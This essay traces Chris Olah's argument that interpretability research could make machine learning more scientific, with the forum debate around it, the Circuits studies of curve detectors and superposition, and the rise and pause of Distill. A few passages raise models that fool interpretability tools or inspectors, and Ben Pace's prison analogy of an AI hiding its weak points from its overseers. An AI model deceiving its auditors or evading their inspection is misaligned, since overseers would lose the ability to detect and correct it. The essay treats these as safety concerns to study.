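# Chris Olah's view that interpretability could make machine learning research more scientific

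## The argument set out in 2019

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model computes by examining its internal workings. Chris Olah, a machine learning researcher who has spent most of his career on interpretability, believes it could change machine learning research as well as explain particular models. Machine learning researchers mostly compete for the best score on standard tests, often with little idea of why their models work. Olah thinks good interpretability tools could lead them to focus on understanding the models they build, which he believes would make AI safer.

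The main early account of Olah's view was written by Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher. On 1 November 2019 he published *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of how to make AI do what people intend. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people across most intellectual work.) At the time, Olah led OpenAI's Clarity team, which studied the insides of AI models, and he had earlier worked at Google Brain. Hubinger wrote the post after long exchanges with Olah but warned that everything in it was an interpretation of Olah's views, "not necessarily what he actually believes".

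Olah replied in the comments that the post was "a pretty accurate description of my present views". He asked readers to credit any novelty to a loose community around *Distill*, an online machine learning journal he had helped to found. He said, for example, that one idea owed much to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen, and that Nick Cammarata had coined its name. He added that not everyone in that community shared his opinions on safety. A later reviewer, who writes as orthonormal, found the content very valuable and described the genre as "weird intellectual ghostwriting".

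### Networks, weights and benchmarks

These models are neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a signal if the total is high enough. Programmers usually choose which neurons connect to which, and training sets the weights. During training, a computer runs the network on many examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors.

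Nobody writes down the procedure a trained network uses to tell a cat from a dog. Olah told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in a 2021 interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, that people cannot write a program that classifies images but can train a network that does. Anyone who has the network can read every weight and still not understand how it works. Olah likens the neurons to the variables in a computer program and the weights to its instructions, and in this analogy interpretability means recovering the program.

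Hubinger reports that Olah thinks it is possible to recover very completely what a network does, something like running a compiler backwards to get code that a person can follow, even if that code is as long as the Linux operating system's kernel. In the comments, Gabriel Goh, a colleague on the Clarity team, proposed as a working standard that the readable version should be able to replace the original network without affecting its final accuracy. This standard is much stricter than requiring a plausible explanation of what the network did with one picture.

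Most researchers judge models by benchmarks, which are fixed tests that score and rank every model. The best score to date is called the "state of the art". Benchmarks make models easy to compare, but they cover only the cases that somebody thought to include. Olah told Wiblin that he worried about problems nobody had anticipated, and about a model that does the right thing for the wrong reasons. For example, a model that optimizes only for reward might behave exactly like a helpful one on every test.

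### Four ways to make AI safer

Hubinger lists four benefits for safety in Olah's order of importance, starting with auditing. Developers would check what a model had learned before releasing it and, if they found something dangerous, discard it and train another. Olah calls this a "mulligan", a golf term for a free second shot. His team was practising with an "auditing game", in which one researcher tampers with a network, for instance by making it label any picture of a dog and a cat together as a rifle. A colleague then has to work out the change by examining the network's insides, without looking at its mistakes. Hubinger adds that auditing depends on the model not actively trying to deceive the interpretability tools.

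Deliberate design comes next. It means improving a model by understanding why it works and where it fails, instead of trying many changes and keeping what scores best. Developers who know why a system works should also have a better idea of when it will fail.

Interpretability could also let developers give a model feedback on both its answer and how it reached that answer, much as teachers ask students to show their work. Olah and his coauthors had warned in an earlier article, which Hubinger quotes, that a model trained to look right under inspection may learn to fool the people inspecting it.

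The last benefit is "microscope AI", an idea that Cammarata named. Researchers would train a model to predict data, then study its insides to learn what it had picked up about the world, and use that knowledge to decide what to do. The model would take no actions. In Olah's example, a microscope for Google Translate would give people access to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the system, as well as its translations. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the AI company Olah later helped start, has since described a need such a tool would meet in biology, where AI has become better at predicting DNA and protein sequence data, but people often cannot understand the patterns it finds and so gain no biological insight from them. Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with AI agents that act for themselves, and he mostly bet on the other benefits.

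### The argument about the field's culture

Deliberate design is a way of making one model. Hubinger goes on to describe a larger hope, about what machine learning researchers do all day and what earns them a job. Set out in steps, it runs like this:

1. Machine learning rewards state-of-the-art scores. The unit of academic credit is the conference paper, which reviewers judge on whether it sets a new record on a benchmark or, more rarely, proves a theorem. Those papers decide who gets hired, promoted and tenured.
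2. Most other sciences reward people for understanding what they study, so machine learning could do the same.
3. With much better interpretability tools, researchers could see why a model does what it does and use that knowledge to build a better one. Understanding would become the way to make progress.
4. A large part of the field would then stop building new models and catalogue what existing ones contain. The entries would be features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve, that a neuron or combination of neurons responds to; a circuit is a small group of features and the weights connecting them, which together carry out a recognisable computation.
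5. Once researchers normally understood at least part of a model, the parts they did not understand would start to look alarming.

Olah explains the change in attitude with an analogy. People who have only seen bridges built by "unprincipled piling of wood" may not realise what to worry about in a bigger bridge. After they have watched an engineer analyse a structure, they notice when nobody has done the analysis. In 2019 it was quite normal to know nothing about how one's own model worked, so it bothered few people.

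Some of these steps are factual claims and others are predictions. The claim about how jobs are allocated in machine learning is factual, and so, roughly, is the comparison with other sciences. The predictions are that understanding will yield better models, that many researchers will take up cataloguing, and that ignorance will come to look alarming. Any of these could be wrong even if the rest are right. For example, researchers might come to understand their models fairly well and still find that trying things at random gets better scores.

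The value judgements are easier to miss. One is that machine learning should resemble the older sciences. Someone who regards it as engineering and wants systems that work can accept every fact about how biologists earn tenure and still see no reason to copy them. Another is that developers should worry about a model they can't explain, even when it has passed every test they could devise. Olah holds both views, and he partly explained his commitment by telling the commenters that he was "probably more motivated by aesthetics than optimism".

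The prediction about alarm matters most for safety, because it could come true while the tools were still incomplete. It also has the least support. Hubinger's only argument for it is the comparison with a bridge, which makes a partial understanding of a neural network seem more informative than it is. Structural analysis gives an engineer the load at which a bridge will fail, but a partial account of a network gives no such figure. Researchers who can explain a tenth of a model might worry about the rest, or they might feel reassured.

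### Converts and newcomers

Hubinger writes that a field can be changed by winning over its existing researchers or by producing new ones. Olah saw three reasons interpretability might attract people already in machine learning. It needs little computing power, so researchers outside the few laboratories able to train the largest models could stay relevant. Impressive results should come easily for some years, because so much remained to be found. The work also fits traditional scientific virtues, which motivate many people even if they count for little in the benchmark culture. Researchers also need to be able to build careers on such work, and *Distill* was Olah's attempt to make that possible.

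Olah looked for new researchers in neuroscience and in systems biology, which studies how proteins and other parts of a cell interact. Neuroscientists trace connections and pathways through animal brains, and systems biologists do something similar with proteins, looking for recurring patterns. Olah thought their standards of evidence and research intuition might be as valuable in interpretability as expertise in machine learning. He expected those who switched could get funding and would find experiments much easier to run. He told Wiblin that neural networks are convenient to study partly because every researcher can study exactly the same one, neuron for neuron.

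### Would it speed up AI as well?

If understanding a model helps people build a better one, interpretability will also make AI more powerful sooner and leave less time to make it safe. Hubinger raises this objection and concedes that it is probably right. Olah's defence depends on whether deliberate design can beat neural architecture search, which automatically tests many model designs and keeps those that score best. If it can, AI will advance faster, but the people advancing it will have learned to understand their models, which Olah expects to help safety considerably. He bets that this benefit will outweigh the harm of faster progress. If design cannot beat search, interpretability will not speed up AI progress but will still be useful for auditing models.

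Interpretability could speed up the field without changing its habits. A team could take one useful insight from an interpretability paper, use it in an automated search, and get a stronger model that it understands no better than the last one.

Raemon, a commenter on the post, had a related worry and said that the defence was interesting but set off a "'clever argument' safeguard". Raemon imagined a world in which opaque methods could never produce general intelligence, while moderately well-understood designs could but would not be reliable enough to be safe. In that world, understanding designs moderately well would be worse than not understanding them at all.

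Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, answered that there was nothing clever about the defence. In almost every technical field, he argued, people make useful things that behave as intended by learning how the parts work and putting them together deliberately, so the direct effect of understanding AI better is good. The danger Raemon described is an indirect effect, and believing in it also requires assuming that there is a stage at which people can build capable systems but not safe ones, and that AI research has not yet reached it. Shah added that if both were true there would be no hope anyway, since researchers would reach the dangerous stage before the safe one. The best plan might then be to advance understanding fast enough to try to skip the dangerous stage, or to work in secret.

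Raemon still put "moderate probability" on the danger. Shah's position is more convincing as a general rule, including for I-beams and aircraft, but it depends on people having time to notice failures and correct them. Shah acknowledged that this outlook would not be very accurate if AI capabilities arrived in a sudden jump. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how gradual progress will be, which arguments about interpretability cannot settle.

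Hubinger made a different argument in the same discussion. He argued that evolution produced general intelligence by blind search, so opaque methods can probably produce it too, and a lack of understanding does not by itself make the world safe. In his view, there are many routes to AGI, some shorter and some safer. If research makes the shortest route a safer one, that helps even if everyone takes it without considering safety.

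Olah's own reply was that existing methods and neural architecture search were "formidable competitors" to deliberate design. He thought deliberate design was so far behind them that interpretability would pay off for safety well before it made AI more capable. He wrote that he would have been more cautious if interpretability had already seemed to be speeding up AI. Two years later he told Wiblin that using interpretability to improve models would be "a bit of a double-edged sword", and that he rather liked that his research generally had not done so.

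The commenter Steven Byrnes had distinguished understanding a particular trained model, which he thought was great for safety, from understanding why one design or training method works better than another, which he thought did a lot for capabilities and little for safety. Olah answered that many people expect the first kind of understanding to lead to the second. He had also interviewed machine learning researchers at leading groups about what would make them care about interpretability, and almost all of them wanted to learn from it how to improve their models. Meeting that demand would be the most likely way to win researchers over, but it would also speed up AI. As long as interpretability cannot improve models, it does little harm, but researchers who focus on benchmark scores have little reason to take it up.

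### Ben Pace on usefulness and security

In replying, Shah assumed that understanding helps people build things that do what they want. Ben Pace, who helped run the Forum, agreed but doubted that this was enough. In *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019), Pace argued that making AI gradually more transparent can make it useful without making it secure.

The example is a prison where the staff make inmates work around the buildings. If the guards start watching office block 17, they can reward good work and punish plotting there. The work improves, but inmates who were planning to dig a tunnel from block 17 now dig it from block 18. The guards get more useful labour, and the prison is as easy to escape from as before. Every weight in a neural network is already visible, so what matters is the level at which people can understand the network. Any harmful computation may sit at a level they have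 not reached.

Pace also uses a bridge as an analogy. In most engineering, a poor bridge falls down, but an AI system that is not quite what its makers wanted may be more like a bridge that looks for its own weak points, hides them, and waits for a chance to use them. Olah's analogy is about builders who learn to inspect their work, and it doesn't account for a structure that works against the inspection.

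The objection applies most strongly to auditing, and Hubinger had conceded part of it by assuming a model that does not try to deceive the tools. Its strength depends on whether anyone has to face a model that does try to deceive them. One commenter replied to Pace that developers can aim to keep powerful adversarial systems from arising. A detector used early enough has to be very reliable, but no powerful system is yet trying to defeat it. This reply also assumed gradual progress. Pace nonetheless wrote that, from a layman's perspective, the research under discussion mostly seemed very helpful.

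### Daniel Filan's review

Daniel Filan wrote the most thorough assessment of Hubinger's post for the *2019 Review* on LessWrong, the Forum's sister site. In this annual review, users look back at posts from roughly two years earlier and vote on which have lasting value; 88 people voted on 116 posts in the 2019 round, and the results came out in February 2021. Filan accepted auditing, deliberate design and feedback on process as good reasons to work on interpretability, and wanted to know what progress people playing the auditing game had made.

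Filan was less convinced by microscope AI and used the game of go as a test. Programs stronger than the best humans had been freely available for a couple of years, and players had learned a good deal from their moves and their estimates of who was winning. But as far as Filan knew, nobody had learned anything new about go from looking inside the programs. Nobody even knew whether they had learned the mathematics of the late endgame, the only part of go that people have fully worked out and the easiest to check. Filan acknowledged that this might be for lack of trying.

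The more serious doubt was whether people can understand powerful systems at all. In 2019, critics kept telling Olah that his methods might work on image models but would fail on models that were much larger, used language, or made plans. He thought this doubt was reasonable, but pointed out that in 2013 nobody had expected so much progress on image models either, and many had thought it impossible to really understand them.

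Filan wanted more evidence than a good record. Hubinger's case for tractability rested largely on Olah's observation that stronger image models seem to have clearer concepts. Filan replied that it is hard to reason confidently about these concepts without knowing how the network constructs them, and that searching for the image that most activates a neuron can produce an unrecognizable picture. Even if a model does use simple concepts, people may be unable to recover them. Humans find their own concepts easy, yet neuroscientists still cannot identify them from the brain's wiring. Olah's team had published work explaining some of a network's internals, but they had inspected neurons and weights by hand. Filan did not expect that to scale, so he thought the public evidence could convince only readers who deferred to the optimists.

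Filan liked the argument that interpretability would become comparatively more accessible to small groups as the leading models grew, but was unsure whether there was any promising way to change the field. Filan asked for a detailed account of what would succeed, preferably with measures that would work only if the change was a good idea, and hoped to know the results in "five or so years".

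## The Circuits articles: a neural network studied as a natural object

Four months after Hubinger's post, Olah described what a more scientific practice might look like. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the first article in the *Distill* series Circuits, proposed closely studying the smallest parts of a trained network, much as early biologists studied tissue under the microscope. Olah wrote most of the text, so it is a more reliable guide to his views than Hubinger's account.

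Most interpretability researchers at the time wanted a simple explanation of everything a network did. Olah's team instead spent thousands of hours on single neurons and their connections, mainly in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, including about a hundred kinds of dog. From this work they drew three claims:

1. Features are the basic units of a neural network. Each corresponds to a "direction", meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer. A single neuron is the simplest case.
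2. Weights connect features into circuits, and researchers can study these rigorously too.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks. Olah and colleagues call this universality.

Olah and colleagues described all three of their claims as speculative and compared them with three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong claim was worth stating even if it might also prove wrong.

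Universality had the weakest support. The team had seen curve detectors and one other kind of feature in four well-known image models, and some simple features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal and said they did not know whether such features were typical. Olah's hope that much of the field would take up cataloguing depends partly on the answer. If universality holds, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and use it on every new model. If it mostly fails, they would have to focus on a few important models and, in the article's words, "hope they stop changing every year".

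### Ten neurons that detect curves

Nearly everyone accepted that the first layers of an image network detect edges. Many researchers doubted that later neurons detect things like ears or cars, and some thought that networks mostly respond to texture. Curves fall between the two. InceptionV1 has a family of ten neurons, fairly early in the network, that respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each neuron prefers a different orientation. Nobody trained the network to find curves, only to label photographs. *Zoom In* gives seven lines of evidence that these neurons really do detect them:

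1. A computer adjusts an image to make a neuron fire as strongly as possible, and the result is reliably a curve. Everything in the image is there because it made the neuron fire, so this shows cause as well as correlation.
2. The photographs that make the neuron fire most strongly contain curves at the expected angle. Those that excite it moderately tend to contain flatter or tilted ones.
3. The neurons respond as expected to artificial drawings of curves, and don't fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners.
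4. When researchers rotate a photograph, one neuron gradually stops firing as the next in the family starts.
5. The weights leading into the neurons spell out a method for detecting curves.
6. The later neurons that rely on curve detectors respond to things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals.
7. Researchers can set the weights of a new network by hand, following their explanation, and get neurons that behave much like the originals.

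*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up article, tested these neurons in detail. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly one of the neurons had responded to each. His labels matched the strong responses well, but the weak responses, which are far more common, were less clear. When the team weighted every response by its strength, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's activity. They attributed the rest to noisy images and labelling mistakes. This has some support, since visualizing what had excited the neuron often revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. He had looked at so many curves that he was seeing afterimages. Still, for a good part of the neuron's activity, the link to curves rests on the team's explanation and not on the blind labels. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could also shift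 the neurons' responses a great deal.

It is fairly easy to work out a curve detector's method from its weights. The detector takes most of its input from simpler curve detectors in the layer before. A five-by-five grid of weights links each simple detector to the later one, with one weight for each position in a small patch of the image. A small curve excites the later neuron if the weight at its position is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. When the two detectors respond to the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, so the later neuron responds to short pieces of curve laid end to end along an arc. When the simple detector responds to the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve facing the wrong way suppresses the neuron. The next neuron in the family has the same pattern of weights, rotated. Olah and colleagues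 could not explain many of the smaller weights.

Rebuilding the circuit is the most demanding of the seven tests because the researcher has to choose actual weights, and the copy will fail if the explanation leaves out something important. By contrast, a researcher can fit a loose explanation to almost any set of pictures after seeing them. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues compared their hand-made neurons with the natural ones on drawn curves and found similar responses across a range of sizes and orientations. This result comes close to the standard Goh proposed in 2019, that a readable version should be able to replace the original, but the match is approximate and covers only one small family of neurons.

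A good copy does not prove that the original works the same way, since two different procedures can give the same answers. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish explanations that match only a network's outputs from those that also match what happens at each step inside, and they think interpretability should aim for the second. The curve work has evidence for both kinds of match, because the team took the copy's design from the original's weights.

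This work was slow. The team expected to understand the curve family in a week but spent months on it. They said that a glance at a few images usually shows what a family of neurons mainly does, and that only a full understanding takes months. Filan's doubt about whether inspection by hand could scale applies to this more detailed work, which also provides the strongest evidence.

### What should count as a good result

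Olah and colleagues borrowed the term "pre-paradigmatic" from Thomas Kuhn, whose book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* describes how sciences form and change. The members of a pre-paradigmatic field have not yet agreed on what they are studying, which methods to use or how to judge results. Tom McGrath, then at DeepMind, had pointed out to them that interpretability fitted this description. Kuhn describes it as an unhappy condition in which researchers struggle to be productive.

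Machine learning researchers wanted to judge the work with a benchmark that would score interpretability methods, and specialists in human-computer interaction wanted user studies. *Zoom In* suggests a third standard, taken from natural science, in which a researcher makes a factual claim about a particular network and others try to disprove it. For example, anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when someone edits its weights. If the account of curve detectors is right, deleting the negative weights should make a neuron more responsive to curves that face the wrong way.

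An editing experiment tests whether a statement about a model is true, while a benchmark or a user study mostly shows whether a method is useful. Testing statements is closer to what Olah wanted from the field, though each statement tested this way covers only a tiny part of the model. Olah and colleagues thought that, with enough effort, claims about a whole model could be broken down into claims about circuits, but they had not done this for any model.

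In 2024 Olah returned to the question of standards with Adam Jermyn, a colleague at Anthropic. Their *Reflections on Qualitative Research* argues that young sciences depend on observations that nobody can yet reduce to a number, such as the discovery of cells. Counting white blood cells came much later, once people knew what a cell was. Olah and Jermyn complain that interpretability papers often define a score, claim that it stands for some property, and then measure it with great care without checking that it tracks the property. They had made a similar mistake themselves. Summary statistics made one of their training methods look promising, and they didn't discover that it wasn't until they looked at the features it produced.

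They propose that researchers trust an observation when it has too much structure to be noise or a product of the instrument. They call this the "signal of structure", and one example is the weights between curve detectors. They also admit that it is very easy to fool oneself with qualitative work. Their test can show that a network contains something to explain, but people may still disagree about what it is, as they did in the most important dispute in the later history of circuits.

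Whether this work is natural science depends partly on how one views neural networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call interpretability a "strange science" because it applies the methods of natural science to objects that are man-made and mathematical. Researchers can repeat any experiment exactly and intervene anywhere in a network, but they still have to guess at hidden structure and test their guesses, much as other scientists do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the project depends on the conjecture that people can understand the general methods networks learn. If this is false, they think, interpretability of this kind is hopeless. Ten curve detectors make the conjecture more plausible for simple features, but they provide little evidence about how a model plans or deceives.

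### Neurons with several meanings

*Zoom In* also described the main obstacle to reading circuits, which is that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several different things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues could find nothing the three had in common. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

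The team proposed superposition as the explanation. In one layer they had found a neuron that detected cars by looking for windows above wheels. In the next layer the car signal seemed to spread over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. They inferred that the network was saving space. A layer with n neurons has only n directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If cars and dogs rarely appear together, the network can store both in the same neurons and still tell them apart later. Superposition is one explanation of polysemanticity, the observation that some neurons have several meanings. A later Alignment Forum post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, urged readers to distinguish the two because polysemanticity can have other causes.

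Many researchers accepted superposition and concluded that neurons were the wrong thing to study. They turned to sparse autoencoders, which papers such as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) proposed for this purpose. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network trained to reproduce the original network's activity from a much longer list of features, only a few of which can be active at a time. If the original network represents many features with few neurons, this should separate them. Gorton (2024) applied the method to InceptionV1 and found that at least some neurons nobody had been able to interpret help represent interpretable features.

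But the autoencoders reproduced their models badly. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that putting a leading autoencoder into one layer of a language model usually made the model perform as if it had been trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, replied that the field didn't know how to judge the quality of autoencoders.

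Researchers then built benchmarks, which Olah had hoped to lead them away from. SAEBench, released in 2025, scores sparse autoencoders on eight measures. It found that improvement on the usual scores did not reliably bring better practical performance, a problem Olah and Jermyn had warned about. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, from the same year, autoencoder features were no better than plain neurons at locating the variables a model uses in a task. These benchmarks helped correct the field, so Olah's case against chasing scores does not apply to every use of benchmarks. But both compare methods, and neither could show whether the original argument for superposition had been sound.

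In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in language models are as sparse a set of features as those from autoencoders. An explanation built from neurons therefore need not have more parts than one built from autoencoder features, which gave researchers another reason to return to neurons.

### Cammarata changes his mind

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who helped find the car circuit and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that he and Olah misread it. He says that if the network had stored the car among the dog neurons for later use, some later neuron should read that combination back out, and none does. He knows of no other published circuit with the required structure.

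*Zoom In* had applied this test to curve detectors, as its sixth line of evidence, but not to the car circuit. So the error does not count against the standard of evidence that Olah's team proposed. They had seen real structure and guessed at its purpose, but did not run the experiment that could have proved them wrong. One of them publicly corrected the error more than six years later, by which time the field had built much of its method on the idea of superposition. That idea does not depend on this one circuit, since other researchers have reported superposition in toy networks and in language models.

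In his main experiment, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes that engineers have since devised to help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to 99–100%. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. A small version might have one neuron for all cars, while a large one has separate neurons for different kinds. If superposition explained why neurons are hard to interpret, the smallest networks should have been the hardest to interpret.

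This is a good design because it changes the architecture and leaves other likely causes unchanged. The outcome is weaker, since "easily interpretable" is a judgement and Cammarata calls the essay an informal working hypothesis. He gives rougher figures for Qwen3-32B, an open language model, treating each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate halves. He estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of the neurons in a language model were interpretable. He acknowledges that the new figures depend on how much weak activity one counts and on what one regards as a single job.

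He thinks most neurons that seem to have unrelated meanings started with one meaning and expanded from it. For example, a neuron that detected the letter sequence "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. This explanation is plausible when researchers can watch the change happen during training. But someone determined to find a link between two meanings usually can, so researchers need to test the explanation in ways that could show it is wrong.

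In November, Olah's colleagues published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of the open language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word or word fragment to a few groups of neurons. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those groups, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. In a harder test, new text written from the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word fragments. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

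Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron fires both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. The 1% figure covers only concepts contributed at the same time, so a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions.

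A companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. Ten days later, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team was turning from full explanation towards nearer-term safety work. One of the main sponsors of work on understanding whole networks has therefore changed its priorities just as the case for that work has revived.

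Not everyone accepts the new picture. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most strongly tied to a concept are consistently polysemantic, though different concepts tend to activate them at different strengths. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that the Goodfire results depend on which texts the researchers used, and asks for tests on gibberish, on patterns the model has never seen and on prompts designed to make it misbehave. The gap is serious for safety, where unexpected cases matter most. The field is also still pre-paradigmatic by Kuhn's description, and researchers disagree about basic terms. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, argues that nobody has a clear account of what a circuit is.

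### Do stronger models become easier to understand?

Hubinger's 2019 post included a conjecture by Olah about how interpretability changes as models improve. Under this conjecture, very simple models are easy to follow, but somewhat stronger ones have muddled concepts because they lack the capacity for clear ones. As models approach human level, their concepts would become clearer and more like ours, but beyond that level the concepts would become increasingly alien.

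Cammarata's results agree with the conjecture that better-designed networks can have clearer concepts, but they suggest a different reason why InceptionV1's concepts were unclear. His small networks had coarse concepts but were still readable, so the problem in InceptionV1 seems to have been the design of its later layers rather than a lack of capacity. Size is only a rough measure of ability, though, and image classifiers test only a narrow part of what Olah had in mind.

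Larger language models may also become harder to understand in a way that the conjecture doesn't cover. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each word or word fragment to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%, the figure from the Goodfire paper. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the three other families of models that don't use a mixture of experts, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1. Even if every one of those neurons had a clear meaning, a full explanation of a single prediction would be far too long for anyone to read. inneratom-ai had not yet tested Cammarata's 90% estimate.

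The prediction of alien concepts is harder to check. Goodfire's researchers have looked at open models with up to trillions of parameters and report similar results, but testingthewaters notes that nobody knows whether their techniques would work on the labs' private designs. If Olah is right, the share of neurons that nobody can describe should grow as models get stronger. Cammarata estimates that share at 2 to 4% for Qwen3-32B, which later studies can use for comparison.

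## Distill, academic credit and who does the research

The Circuits articles appeared in *Distill*, a journal that Olah and Shan Carter launched in March 2017, when both worked at Google Brain. They hoped the journal would change what counts as research in machine learning. Olah and Carter (2017) gave their reasons in *Research Debt*, an essay they published there two days after the launch.

### Research debt

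Research debt is the explanatory work that researchers have left undone. Poor explanations, clumsy notation and ideas that nobody has worked into a clear form all add to it. Olah and Carter compare learning a field to climbing a mountain. Each generation leaves new results at the top, so the next one has further to climb. Many researchers regard the climb as a rite of passage, but Olah and Carter think much of it is unnecessary, because good tutorials, reviews and textbooks could serve as staircases.

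An author explains an idea once, but every reader has to work to understand it. Suppose a field has N people who all want to follow each other's work. Each person writes one explanation and reads N−1, so their effort is roughly a + bN, where a is the effort of explaining their own work and b is the effort of understanding someone else's. Across the field, the total effort of explaining grows in proportion to N, and the total effort of understanding grows in proportion to N². Better explanations raise a but lower b, which saves a lot of work in a large field. If b stays high, people cope by specialising, and the field fragments.

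Olah and Carter argue that explaining an idea well often means transforming it, which can take as much insight as the original discovery. But people who wanted to do this work had no career path and few role models, because others did not see it as a real contribution. Olah and Carter mostly reject the more cynical explanation that researchers like their work to look difficult. In their experience, good researchers gain more by going after new results.

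### A journal as an adapter

Researchers who made interactive explanations often got no credit for them unless they also wrote a conventional paper. The home page of the journal *Distill*, titled *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, calls these extra papers "proxy papers" and says they multiply the effort. *Distill* would let the explanation itself be the publication. Nielsen (2017), a member of its steering committee, wrote in the launch announcement, also titled *Distill*, that the journal had a serial number and a place in the standard citation registry, and that its articles would appear in Google Scholar. A hiring committee could then treat an interactive diagram much like a conventional paper.

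The editors called this an adapter between traditional and online publishing. Hubinger used the same word in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* but gave the journal the larger aim of winning academic recognition for research based on deliberate design and microscope AI. The journal's own statements are mostly about explanations and visualisations, though its home page also says that people need to understand machine learning to control it safely. *Distill*'s history is therefore a good test of whether a new venue can change what earns academic credit, but a weaker test of whether researchers would take up deliberate design.

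By August 2018 the journal had published 12 papers. *Distill* (2018) reported more than a million readers and an average of 23 citations per paper, which would have put it in the top 2% of indexed journals. The editors called the comparison somewhat unfair, because a journal that publishes few papers can more easily limit itself to influential ones. Some articles came with notebooks that let readers rerun the experiments in a browser, and about 3% of the people who saw those articles opened a notebook. These figures don't show whether publishing in the journal helped authors get jobs or promotions, which it was meant to do.

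The articles took a lot of work to make. Few researchers had the necessary design skills, so volunteer editors helped them, spending 20 to 80 hours on an article on top of their normal jobs. The same editors then had to decide whether to accept the articles they had helped with, which they found paralysing. Some authors got slow, indecisive reviews. The editors also ran a prize for outstanding explanations. They received 59 entries, some of them lecture series many hours long, and had not managed to award the prize by the time of their report.

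### Why the editors stopped

In July 2021 *Distill* announced a one-year hiatus, which has since become indefinite. Olah drafted the notice with Nick Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam, and they wrote that after four years "we no longer believe this theory of impact" (*Distill* 2021). So Olah, who had helped design the adapter, was reporting that it had not worked.

They had expected institutions to take unusual work more seriously once a journal published it. In practice, liberal institutions judged good articles on their merits wherever they appeared, and conservative ones ignored them even in *Distill*. In a podcast interview the same year, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah said the journal made a difference only to a small group of institutions between the two.

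The editors also changed their minds about what held authors back, and now thought the main obstacles were the effort an article took and the rare mix of scientific and design skill it required. Olah said on the podcast that people who write such articles do it because they feel strongly that they must. He said that even if a university treated a tutorial as equal to an ordinary paper, few people would do five times as much work to write one.

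These two findings fit together less neatly than the notice suggests. If conservative institutions never changed what they rewarded, most researchers never faced the new incentive, so the journal could not show how they would have responded. Olah's estimate of the effort still gives reason to doubt that equal credit would have been enough. Daniel Filan had reached a similar view before the hiatus, in the review posted under *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. Filan thought *Distill* was an interesting step, but that interpretability still took too much effort for the reward compared with other work an enterprising machine learning researcher could do.

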